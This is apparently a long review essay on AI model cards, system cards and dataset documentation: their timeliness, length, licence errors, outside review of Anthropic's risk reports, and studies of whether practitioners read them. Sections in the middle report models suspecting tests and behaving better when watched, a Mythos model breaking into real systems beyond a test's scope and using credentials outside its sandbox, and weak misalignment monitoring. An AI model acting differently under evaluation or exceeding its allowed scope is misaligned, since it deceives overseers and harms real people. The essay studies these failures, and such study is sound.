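xAI then published cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But in July 2026 the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 without a card or any safety results, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*. Forkast later reported that another Grok model had also arrived without one. By then xAI had written several cards, so inexperience can't explain the gap. Having documented one model evidently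 didn't commit the company to documenting the next.

Large American AI companies now commonly publish model cards at or near launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long cards for the models they released in September 2026. Google's record is harder to check because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which covers dozens of models, gives only one date for each, usually that of the latest update. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, is 27 June 2025, which doesn't show that there was an earlier card or that it was delayed.

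On 23 November 2026 the page listed a card for Gemini 4 Argon but not for Gemini 4 Neon, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis says came out five days earlier. Google may have published a card for Neon elsewhere or been slow to update the list, so the missing entry doesn't prove there was no card.

Chinese companies publish much less about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of the models, that only nine had such results by launch, and that 813 had no safety disclosure.

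The companies may have run tests in private. The count also gives all 857 releases equal weight, however minor, so it is more like a count of all Hugging Face models than a review of flagship products. Without a similar count for American companies, the 3.6% can't measure the difference between the two countries.

### Are longer cards more informative?

Some system cards are now as long as books. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered about 476,000 words of documentation on recent models, including 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, was 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' index *Model Cards*.

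The cards also differ in what they cover. Some consist mostly of scores on standard tests, while others give more space to safety or to the decision to release. The number of measurements they report ranges from a few to dozens. Mamirov and colleagues found similar differences in late 2025. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 covered the model's attempts to cheat on tasks and its possible welfare, OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, and Meta's for Llama 4 emphasized the environment.

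Even matching scores can be hard to compare, because two companies may use the same test but give their models different tools or more time to reason. Campsie and colleagues write that Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation, even though xAI had published cards for earlier ones. Whether that is right depends largely on what counts as extensive.

Page count is a poor measure of disclosure because companies can write at length about some subjects and say nothing about others. Anthropic and OpenAI are known for detailed safety reporting, yet neither scored any points for training data properties or computing power in the 2025 index. Meta estimated in its brief Llama 4 model card that training emitted 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases, while Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed nothing about their models' environmental impact.

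A document can also get longer because a company explains why it is withholding something. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers to the index grew longer between 2023 and 2025, partly because the researchers asked for fuller answers and partly because companies acknowledged or justified omissions where they had previously left items blank. These explanations may be useful, but they don't provide the missing information.

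Some of the added length is worthwhile. A model that can write software and act on its own needs more tests than one that labels photographs, and describing a test's conditions carefully takes space. A fairer comparison would check whether each company published a specific item, such as the results of tests for help with cyberattacks, in how much detail, and how many days before or after launch. Google's six-page card of April 2025, for example, lacked a result that its customers needed. Google added it in an updated card about six weeks after customers could first use the model.

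## Is what the documents say accurate?

A card can be complete and published on time but still be wrong. For datasets, the best evidence on accuracy concerns licences, because anyone can compare the licence on a dataset's page with the one its creators chose. For the long documents that AI companies publish about their own models, the best evidence comes from a few outside reviewers who have seen some of the companies' private records.

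### Four ways a document can mislead

Some statements are false, such as a wrong licence or test score. Outsiders can catch these if they have something to compare them with. When a developer lets people download a model, anyone with enough computing power can rerun its tests. Liu and colleagues found that some Hugging Face users had trouble reproducing published scores, although only 12 of the 662 discussion threads were about scores on standard tests. A failed attempt doesn't prove the developer's figure was false, since the user may have chosen different settings. If a company keeps both the model and the test private, outsiders can't repeat the test at all.

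A true statement can also go out of date. A developer may update a model but not its card, or change a licence after other people have copied the old one. Brundage and colleagues warn that a safety audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Outsiders can check whether a card is older than the latest version of the model, but they won't know about a change the company never announced.

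Copied text can also make a card inaccurate. Many developers make a model by further training someone else's, and they may start from the original card. A copied description of the original training data may still be correct, but a copied test score may be wrong because further training changes how a model behaves. Software can easily find copied passages, such as the standard text on carbon emissions in 542 Hugging Face cards, but checking whether a copied score is right for the new model requires testing that model.

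Finally, a true statement can still mislead if it leaves something out. Winecoff and Bogen point out that what a company publishes may not reflect the most relevant details in its internal documents. Outsiders can rarely detect this because they would need to see those documents.

### Wrong and missing dataset licences

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections, which developers use to teach a language model to follow instructions after its basic training. The team, which included lawyers, recorded the licence shown for each dataset on Hugging Face, on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Papers with Code, an index of research. They then looked for any licence the dataset's creators had given the data itself, and sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use.

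| Site | Datasets with no licence listed | Listed licences in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 54% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the counts in the paper and excludes datasets for which the site listed no licence. The paper also reports a higher error rate for Hugging Face, 66%, but that figure counts a blank licence field as an error whenever the team found a licence elsewhere.

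Most of the datasets with no licence listed on Hugging Face did have one elsewhere. The team found licences for 894 of these 1,289 datasets by reading papers and project pages.

Wrong entries are more dangerous than blank ones, because a cautious developer will usually avoid a dataset with no licence listed. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, but the team confirmed this for only 176 (38%). They found no licence for another 164. The remaining 122 (26%) were licensed only for non-commercial or academic use, so a company that relied on the site's labels and used them commercially would have broken their terms.

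Mahari and colleagues think that when a dataset is uploaded to another site with the wrong licence, the uploader has usually copied the licence for the code that produced the data. Researchers often publish the code and data together, and the code has its own, more permissive licence.

The percentages are less general than the sample size suggests. Five of the collections supplied 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, and the team didn't remove datasets that appeared in more than one collection. A few compilers' habits could therefore have strongly affected the results. The audit also covered only text datasets that were popular enough for experts to select.

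Even so, the problem has probably become more important since. In the audit, 61% of datasets released in 2023 barred commercial use, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years, so developers now have more restrictions they could miss. Blank licence fields were still common on Hugging Face in 2024.

Pepe and colleagues looked for licence conflicts in public software projects that use Hugging Face models and found several possible violations of the models' licences. Some developers may not have known the terms because the model's page didn't show them, but others may have ignored a licence that was there.

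### How a restriction gets lost

Suppose a university releases a set of exam questions for non-commercial use only. A second team combines it with 200 other datasets and posts the collection on GitHub with a permissive licence meant for the team's own code. A volunteer uploads the collection to Hugging Face and copies that licence into the licence field. A company searching the site for data it can use commercially finds the collection, trains a model on it and sells the model. Without anyone having lied, the model's card now offers customers a permission that the university never gave.

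A customer who wants to check the card now has to trace the data back through three sets of documents. Each person in the chain could have caught the error by reading the university's own page, but they would also have had to read the source pages for the 200 other datasets.

Mahari and colleagues cite a case in which a restriction on training data was missing from the model's licence. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. WizardCoder, a model that writes software, came out in 2023 with a licence allowing commercial use, although its developers had trained it on output from OpenAI's models. This isn't necessarily illegal, because OpenAI's terms are a contract with its customers, and it's disputed whether they bind someone who got the text from a third party. But a business choosing WizardCoder would want to know about the dispute, and it couldn't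 learn of it from the licence alone.

The legal uncertainty also affects the audit's error rate. Mahari and colleagues treated OpenAI's terms, which made up 12.3% of the licences they recorded, as a non-commercial licence. A more lenient reading would lower the error rate somewhat.

To stop restrictions getting lost, the team built a tool that automatically lists the source and licence of every dataset in a collection. Developers can paste the list into their own documentation. This is a good use of automation because copying a licence correctly doesn't take deep reflection, and software can do it for hundreds of datasets at once.

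### Errors and omissions in Anthropic's risk reports

Readers can't check a company's statements about safety against a public source. Most of what is known about their accuracy comes from Anthropic, which has let outsiders review its risk reports. Unlike its system cards, these reports assess the danger from all the company's models over several months. Because other companies have had fewer such reviews, the errors below don't show that Anthropic is less accurate.

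The main reviewer is METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey about how the model was used inside the company. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also judged the survey too small, and its questions too coarse, to be good evidence about the overall risk.

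METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Based on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion was correct would have missed the weakness of the report's argument for it.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed the February version and a March revision of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Outside review can therefore improve a document even after publication, though readers of the first version may never see the second.

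Anthropic has also corrected its own statements. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, because a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Its staff had searched about 141,000 test records. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, they found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million records, which found no other cases as serious.

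The July statement was probably honest but incomplete. Nobody outside the company could have learned of the fourth incident from public documents, and it became known partly because outsiders were about to look at the records.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's 186-page report, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for misuse. As a result, it revised a past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

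The August report also contains a true statement that misleads. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low, but it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

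Anthropic's public figure of "less than two" matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false, but a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

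### METR's October 2026 review

The most important part of the August report concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

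Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

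The reason for the low rating matters to anyone who relies on it. The rating may still hold for the next model if good safeguards keep the risk low. But if the risk is low only because the models lack the ability to do serious harm, the rating could be out of date with the next release, and Anthropic's methods might not detect the change.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the process.

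Reviewers can check whether a listed licence is the one the authors chose, but there is no agreed way to measure whether "low risk" is correct. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Reviewers can therefore check the facts in a report and the reasoning that connects them, but they have to rely on judgement for the conclusion.

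### What happens when a model suspects a test

To find out how a model might behave in a difficult situation, companies usually stage one. They might give it access to a fake company's email and see whether the model misuses it. Recent models write out some of their reasoning before they act, and they sometimes write that the situation may be a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results in its system card will be too favourable, even if the company reports them honestly.

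The effect can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it classifies a situation as a likely test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it classifies 96% of the company's trials as likely tests, the misbehaviour rate on the card will be about 1.4%. If it classifies only 5% of real uses that way, the rate in real use will be about 9.6%.

The 96% in the example is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The other numbers in the example are invented, because it is hard to measure how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. With Mythos 5.2, only 4% of cases were left for comparison.

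A model can also consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and it may behave the same either way. But the high figure fits a wider trend. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

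Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer system for testing), the model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026), Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic said made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Better training may explain the whole improvement, or part of it may come from the model having become better at recognising the sandbox.

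XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

Those tests followed an incident in which suspicion seems to have had the opposite effect. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had left the model's internet connection on, as it usually did then. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

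Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test for AISI to find out why. In its written reasoning, the model often described its targets as simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

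Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A company might leave such behaviour out of a system card, or play it down, on the grounds that the model thought nobody would get hurt. If companies discount bad results for this reason but accept good results from models that also suspected a test, both choices will make their cards too optimistic.

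### Assessors inside the companies

Since public documents can't settle these questions, some companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. In October the company announced that six METR staff had this access, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

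OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

METR's assessment, published on 5 November, shows how redactions work in practice. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to late October, and together worked the hours of two or three full-time employees. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and reviewed internal data on computing power, test results and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

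METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR about the reasons for its estimate. METR explains in its accompanying review of the risk report that it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

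Redactions don't always affect a report's conclusions. METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A short statement like this would be just as useful in a system card, where readers currently have to guess how much the company left out.

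Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Financial auditors with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

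These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but METR can find errors without a regulator's powers. It caught the miscounted survey answer with much less access than it has now, and it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once. The lack of authority matters more if the risk turns out to be high, because a company would then have a stronger reason to restrict access or redact an embarrassing finding.

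Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. They consider the lowest level the best that auditors had achieved by January 2026, and at that level auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

Employees who write the documents know more than most auditors, but they seldom speak publicly. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). A broken culture could affect which tests a company runs and how it describes the results, so the criticism is a reason to read OpenAI's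 cards more carefully, though it isn't evidence that any particular statement in them is false.

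## Do people read the documentation when choosing a dataset or model?

Nobody appears to have published data that would answer this question directly, such as how many visitors to a model's page scroll through its card, which links they click or where they look. Hugging Face publishes each model's downloads over the past 30 days and its total likes, but people can download or like a model without reading about it. A developer who copies a line of code from a tutorial may never open the model's page.

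The available evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from surveys and download counts. The strongest evidence is an experiment in which researchers added model cards to 42 models and tracked their downloads.

### What readers say they want

Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022) surveyed eight people, including two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer, a research intern and an executive assistant. They ranked the sections of a model card by which they would look at first, and the section on bias, risks and limitations came second.

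The sample is tiny, and there are two other reasons to doubt that people at work read this section so early. The rankings roughly followed the order in which the survey listed the sections, so they may partly reflect that order. People may also overstate how often they read about risks because it sounds responsible. When asked what they needed to know about a model, three people named its task or subject area, two named the training data and two wanted instructions with code. Bias and limitations apparently came up once, as did the licence.

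The respondents also preferred short cards. They found an ordinary Hugging Face card concise and readable, but most found an elaborate interactive version overwhelming.

Practitioners inside companies often skim a document and then ask for a meeting, so even a careful user may read only enough to know what to ask. Someone choosing a model from a public repository can usually only post a question on the model's page, and Liu and colleagues found that people seldom ask about bias there.

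Readers of dataset cards often won't find practical help. Yang and colleagues had five PhD students rate 150 cards on a scale from 0 to 5. The cards averaged 2.92 for their description of the dataset but only 1.14 for guidance on using it. The students' overall ratings depended most on how comprehensive a card was. But the students read the cards because the researchers asked them to, and someone comparing 20 datasets may well prefer a short card.

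### Popularity as a shortcut

Hugging Face hosted more than 2.6 million public models in February 2026, too many for anyone to read every card. Users can sort the list by downloads or likes, and many seem to start there. Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, reviewed 18 studies of how people reuse models from the site. They tested one claim from those studies, that engineers choose models largely by popularity, by counting the new models people had made from each existing one. They found that people had made more new models from the popular ones.

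That finding fits the claim but doesn't prove it. Engineers may pick a model because it's popular, or it may be popular because many engineers have independently found that it's good.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) evaluated 500 models that label text by sentiment and found that the popular ones didn't necessarily perform better. Reading the model cards would have been of limited help, because about 80% of the models lacked detailed information on the model, its training and its evaluation. About 88% of the developers overstated their model's performance in the card, though not necessarily dishonestly, since models often do worse on data unlike the data their developers used for testing. An engineer who wants to judge accuracy may therefore be sensible to skip the card and try the model on their own examples, but a quick trial is much less likely to reveal a problem with consent or a bias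 against a group missing from those examples.

Popular models have better cards on average. Jones and colleagues graded documentation from 0 to 5, and the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least downloaded. The largest recent comparison, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covered 66,909 models that were at least six months old and had at least two likes. It compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, once by downloads and once by likes. On both measures, the popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to research papers and to GitHub.

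Wu and colleagues then trained a program to predict popularity from 31 features of a model and its page. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads, and 85% when it was measured by likes. The useful features included the number of files and the size of the model as well as features of the card.

None of the 31 features records whether a card names limitations or unsuitable uses, so the study can't show whether people favour models with candid warnings. It also can't show what causes popularity.

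### The experiment with 42 models

*What's documented in AI?* reports an experiment intended to separate cause from effect. The researchers took models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face that dated from 2021 or 2022 and had no card, or one of 100 words or fewer. One researcher, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 of these models, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each.

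The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they randomly chose 92 models that met the same conditions and left them alone. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before the upload with the three weeks after.

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because downloads across the whole site rise and fall. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group that received cards. In their equation,

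Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃TP

Y is a model's downloads divided by its own average before the upload, T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for controls, and P is 1 after the upload and 0 before. Both groups therefore average 1 before the upload, which makes β₀ equal to 1 and β₁ equal to 0. β₂ is the change among the controls, and β₃ is any extra change among the models that received cards, which is the estimated effect of the card. The division also gives a model with 200 downloads a week the same weight as one with 200,000.

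| Batch | Change in downloads, models with new cards | Change in downloads, controls |
|---|---|---|
| 26 models, week of 7 November | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (95% interval 0.5 to 4.4) |
| 16 models, week of 14 November | +29.0% (95% interval 10.6 to 47.5) | not statistically significant |

In the first batch, the estimated effect is practically zero (2.2 minus 2.4, or −0.2 percentage points). In the second, downloads rose by 29.0%, significantly more than among the controls (p = 0.01). The paper's text doesn't give the controls' change in that batch, and a change can be real without being statistically significant. If the controls had risen by 5%, for example, the effect of the cards would be 24 percentage points.

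The paper sums up the two results as a "moderate" increase in downloads. A simple average over all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%, but nearly all of it comes from the batch of 16.

### Does Thanksgiving explain the difference?

The researchers suggest that American Thanksgiving hid the effect in the first batch, because people were less likely to download models then, however good the card. The dates don't support this. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November in 2022, within three weeks of both uploads, so if it hid the effect in one batch, it should have hidden it in the other.

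The control group is another problem for this explanation. A general holiday slump would have lowered the controls' downloads too, and the method would have subtracted it. Downloads of the first batch's controls instead rose slightly. Thanksgiving could still have weakened the effect if the people who browse cards went on holiday while automated systems kept downloading, but that would have happened in both batches.

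Chance could explain the difference between the batches, but this is less likely because the two intervals for the models with new cards don't overlap. The second batch may have contained several models that were about to become more popular anyway, and with only 16 models, a few of these would raise the average considerably. A single model with a very large rise in popularity probably couldn't explain the result, because it would have made the interval wide enough to include zero. The two batches may also have contained different kinds of model, some of which benefit more from a card.

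The paper also doesn't report how the team chose the 42 models from those that qualified. If the employee picked models that were easier to write about, perhaps because they had a published paper, those models might have changed differently from the controls even without cards. Difference-in-differences depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a detailed card can attract downloads, and it doesn't show how often that happens. The researchers call for larger randomised studies. These wouldn't be expensive, because at 40 minutes a card, one person could document another 500 models in about two months of full-time work.

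### Why more downloads don't mean more careful use

Even a clear rise in downloads wouldn't show that people had read the cards. A 600-word page gives search engines more text to match than a blank one, and some visitors may take a long card as a sign of a serious project without reading past the first paragraph. Wu and colleagues point out that download counts include automatic retrievals by software, so one new user with a busy server could add more downloads than many people who read the card.

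A card that worked as Mitchell and colleagues intended would also deter some people from using the model. Suppose a new card leads ten more people to download a model and leads four others, who had planned an unsuitable use, to look elsewhere. Downloads rise by six, just as they would if the card had attracted six people and deterred nobody, but in that second case it would have prevented no misuse. A card with an unusually effective warning might reduce downloads, which would have been a failure by the experiment's measure.

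Yang and colleagues tried to measure the value of one section of a dataset card, the instructions for using the data, but only by simulation. They trained BERT, an early language model, to predict a dataset's popularity from the text of its card, on a scale from 0 for the least downloaded dataset created in a given month to 1 for the most downloaded. They then deleted the usage section from 567 cards and ran the model again. The average predicted score fell from 0.3917 to 0.3732.

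The paper's main text mistakenly describes this as a 1.85% decrease in downloads. The drop is 0.0185 on a scale of rank, where a small move could mean a few downloads or thousands, depending on the dataset's position. Nobody edited the cards on the site, so users never saw the changes. The program had learned only what the cards of popular datasets tend to look like. Its prediction may have dropped because careful, well-known teams tend to write usage sections, or simply because the card was shorter.

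It is also puzzling that there are only 567 cards, less than 8% of the 7,433 in the study, when the main text says that a third of cards have a usage section. Yang and colleagues recommend a randomised trial of adding a usage section to cards without one. Such a trial would at least measure what people do, though still by counting downloads.

### Do users respect the limits that a card states?

Studies of model selection don't compare the uses that a card rules out with how people then use the model. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether warnings work outside the laboratory, and popular models' cards contain plenty of warnings to study. *What's documented in AI?* found that 44.6% of the sections on uses in the cards of the 100 most downloaded models named a use to avoid, compared with 8.1% of such sections across all cards. Disclaimers appeared in 89.2% of the top models'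 limitations sections and 11.6% of limitations sections overall.

Some of these limits are specific enough to check. In one card quoted in the paper, the developers say they don't currently intend the model for any production use, commercial or otherwise. Researchers could look for public software that runs such a model and see what the software does. Wu and colleagues mention an existing collection, PeaTMOSS, that links Hugging Face models to the GitHub projects using them. To find out whether the warning made a difference, researchers would also need to look at similar models without one, since most people may avoid an obviously bad use anyway.

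The method would miss products whose code is private, which probably include many of the most consequential ones. It would also fail when a card's limits are vague. For example, if the only rule in a card is that third parties are responsible for reducing the risks of using the model, no project can clearly break it.

The closest evidence concerns legal terms. Pepe and colleagues found public projects that may have violated the licences of the models they used, and some developers have kept using datasets after the creators withdrew them. Neither finding shows whether the developers had read the relevant page.

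### A card for people who have to set a threshold

The case for documentation is stronger when a reader has a particular decision to make and the card contains the figures for it. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM), along with the *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026). Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free. ROOST, which makes free safety software and was one of OpenAI's launch partners, describes the card as the first for any classifier of this kind in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

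Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but new images have no fingerprint to match. A classifier scores each new image, and the platform acts on scores above a threshold it chooses. A low threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures, which people then have to review. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that the model card gives platforms what they need to set the threshold and decide when a person should step in.

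The card's most striking result is that the classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. If the test images are representative, the classifier misses almost four in ten images in the first group. A platform that knows this could lower its threshold and pay for more reviewers, or run a second detection tool. According to ROOST, the card also reports that results were weaker for the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. A platform that hosts mainly video would want to know that before relying on it.

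The card also explains why precision, the share of flagged images that really show abuse, can be very different on a live platform from what it was in testing. One reason is that abuse images are rare among ordinary uploads. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a test set of 1,000 abuse images and 1,000 harmless ones, it would flag 900 of the former and one of the latter. On a platform where ten uploads in every million show abuse, it would flag nine abuse images and about 1,000 harmless ones. A safety team that planned its staffing from the test result would be overwhelmed. (The numbers are invented, but the problem affects any search for something rare.)

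The card is less useful for choosing between classifiers, because the competing products have no cards. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, an earlier call for such documents, explains that some classifiers learn from real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. The second type can miss images in which the child's face isn't visible, so a buyer who doesn't know which type a product is can't predict what it will miss. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether OpenAI's competitors do better or worse for Black children. A buyer could reject OpenAI's classifier because of its published gap and choose one with a larger, undisclosed gap.

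Both articles were written by people who had campaigned for such cards, including Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, and Camille François of ROOST. Their argument about what a safety team could do with the figures is convincing, but they don't report a team that has done it. Rodriguez and colleagues published their article only eight days after the card came out.

Early results from customers also don't show whether people read the documentation when choosing a model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at the AI company fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and another company, invideo AI, banned a user in one in four flagged cases. Both companies tested the classifier before its release, and the published card has a section on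 partner testing, so the card can't have guided those tests.

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide who a disclosure is for and which decisions it should inform before they write it. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it. The classifier's card comes close to their ideal because most of its readers will be safety teams with similar decisions to make. A 200-page system card has to serve researchers, customers and governments, so any one reader may have to search through a lot of material meant for others.

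This small audience also makes it unusually practical to find out whether people act on the card. Organisations have to apply for access, so OpenAI knows who they are and could ask each one which threshold it uses, how it chose that threshold and whether it changed anything after seeing the figures for different groups. Coop, ROOST's free tool for reviewing and reporting images, already displays model card fields for every outside classifier it supports, even if the developer has left them empty. ROOST could show a random half of new users the detection rates next to the threshold setting and give the other half a link to the card. If the first group chose different thresholds or sent more borderline images to reviewers, that would be good evidence that the figures had changed their decisions.

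## Does reading a datasheet or model card change what practitioners notice or decide?

Laboratory studies suggest that documentation helps some practitioners notice problems and reason about them. There is much less evidence that it changes their decisions. The studies can't show how many people would open the documents at work.

### An experiment with a flawed dataset

In her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Boyd tested a datasheet on 23 people who worked with machine learning. Twelve were employees, eight were students, and on average they had 3.5 years of experience. She published the experiment as a paper in 2021.

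Each participant read a brief from an imaginary jewellery chain, which wanted software to find faces in its security footage, recognise repeat offenders and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. They also received 171 photographs of faces. Boyd called these a random sample from a larger dataset, but she had picked them so that about 71% appeared to be of men and 89% of white people. A model trained on them would probably make more mistakes with women and people who aren't white.

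She also gave 11 randomly chosen participants a datasheet based on the questions Gebru and colleagues had proposed. The datasheet disclosed two of the problems. The photographs reflected the mostly white and male users of the website they came from, and the people in them hadn't necessarily agreed to have them published.

Participants worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud while Boyd recorded their voices and screens. She asked them to consider whether and how to use the data, without revealing her interest in ethics. She then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with direct questions about ethical or legal problems. She could therefore separate the issues people raised unprompted from those they raised only when asked.

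| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without one (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| During the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

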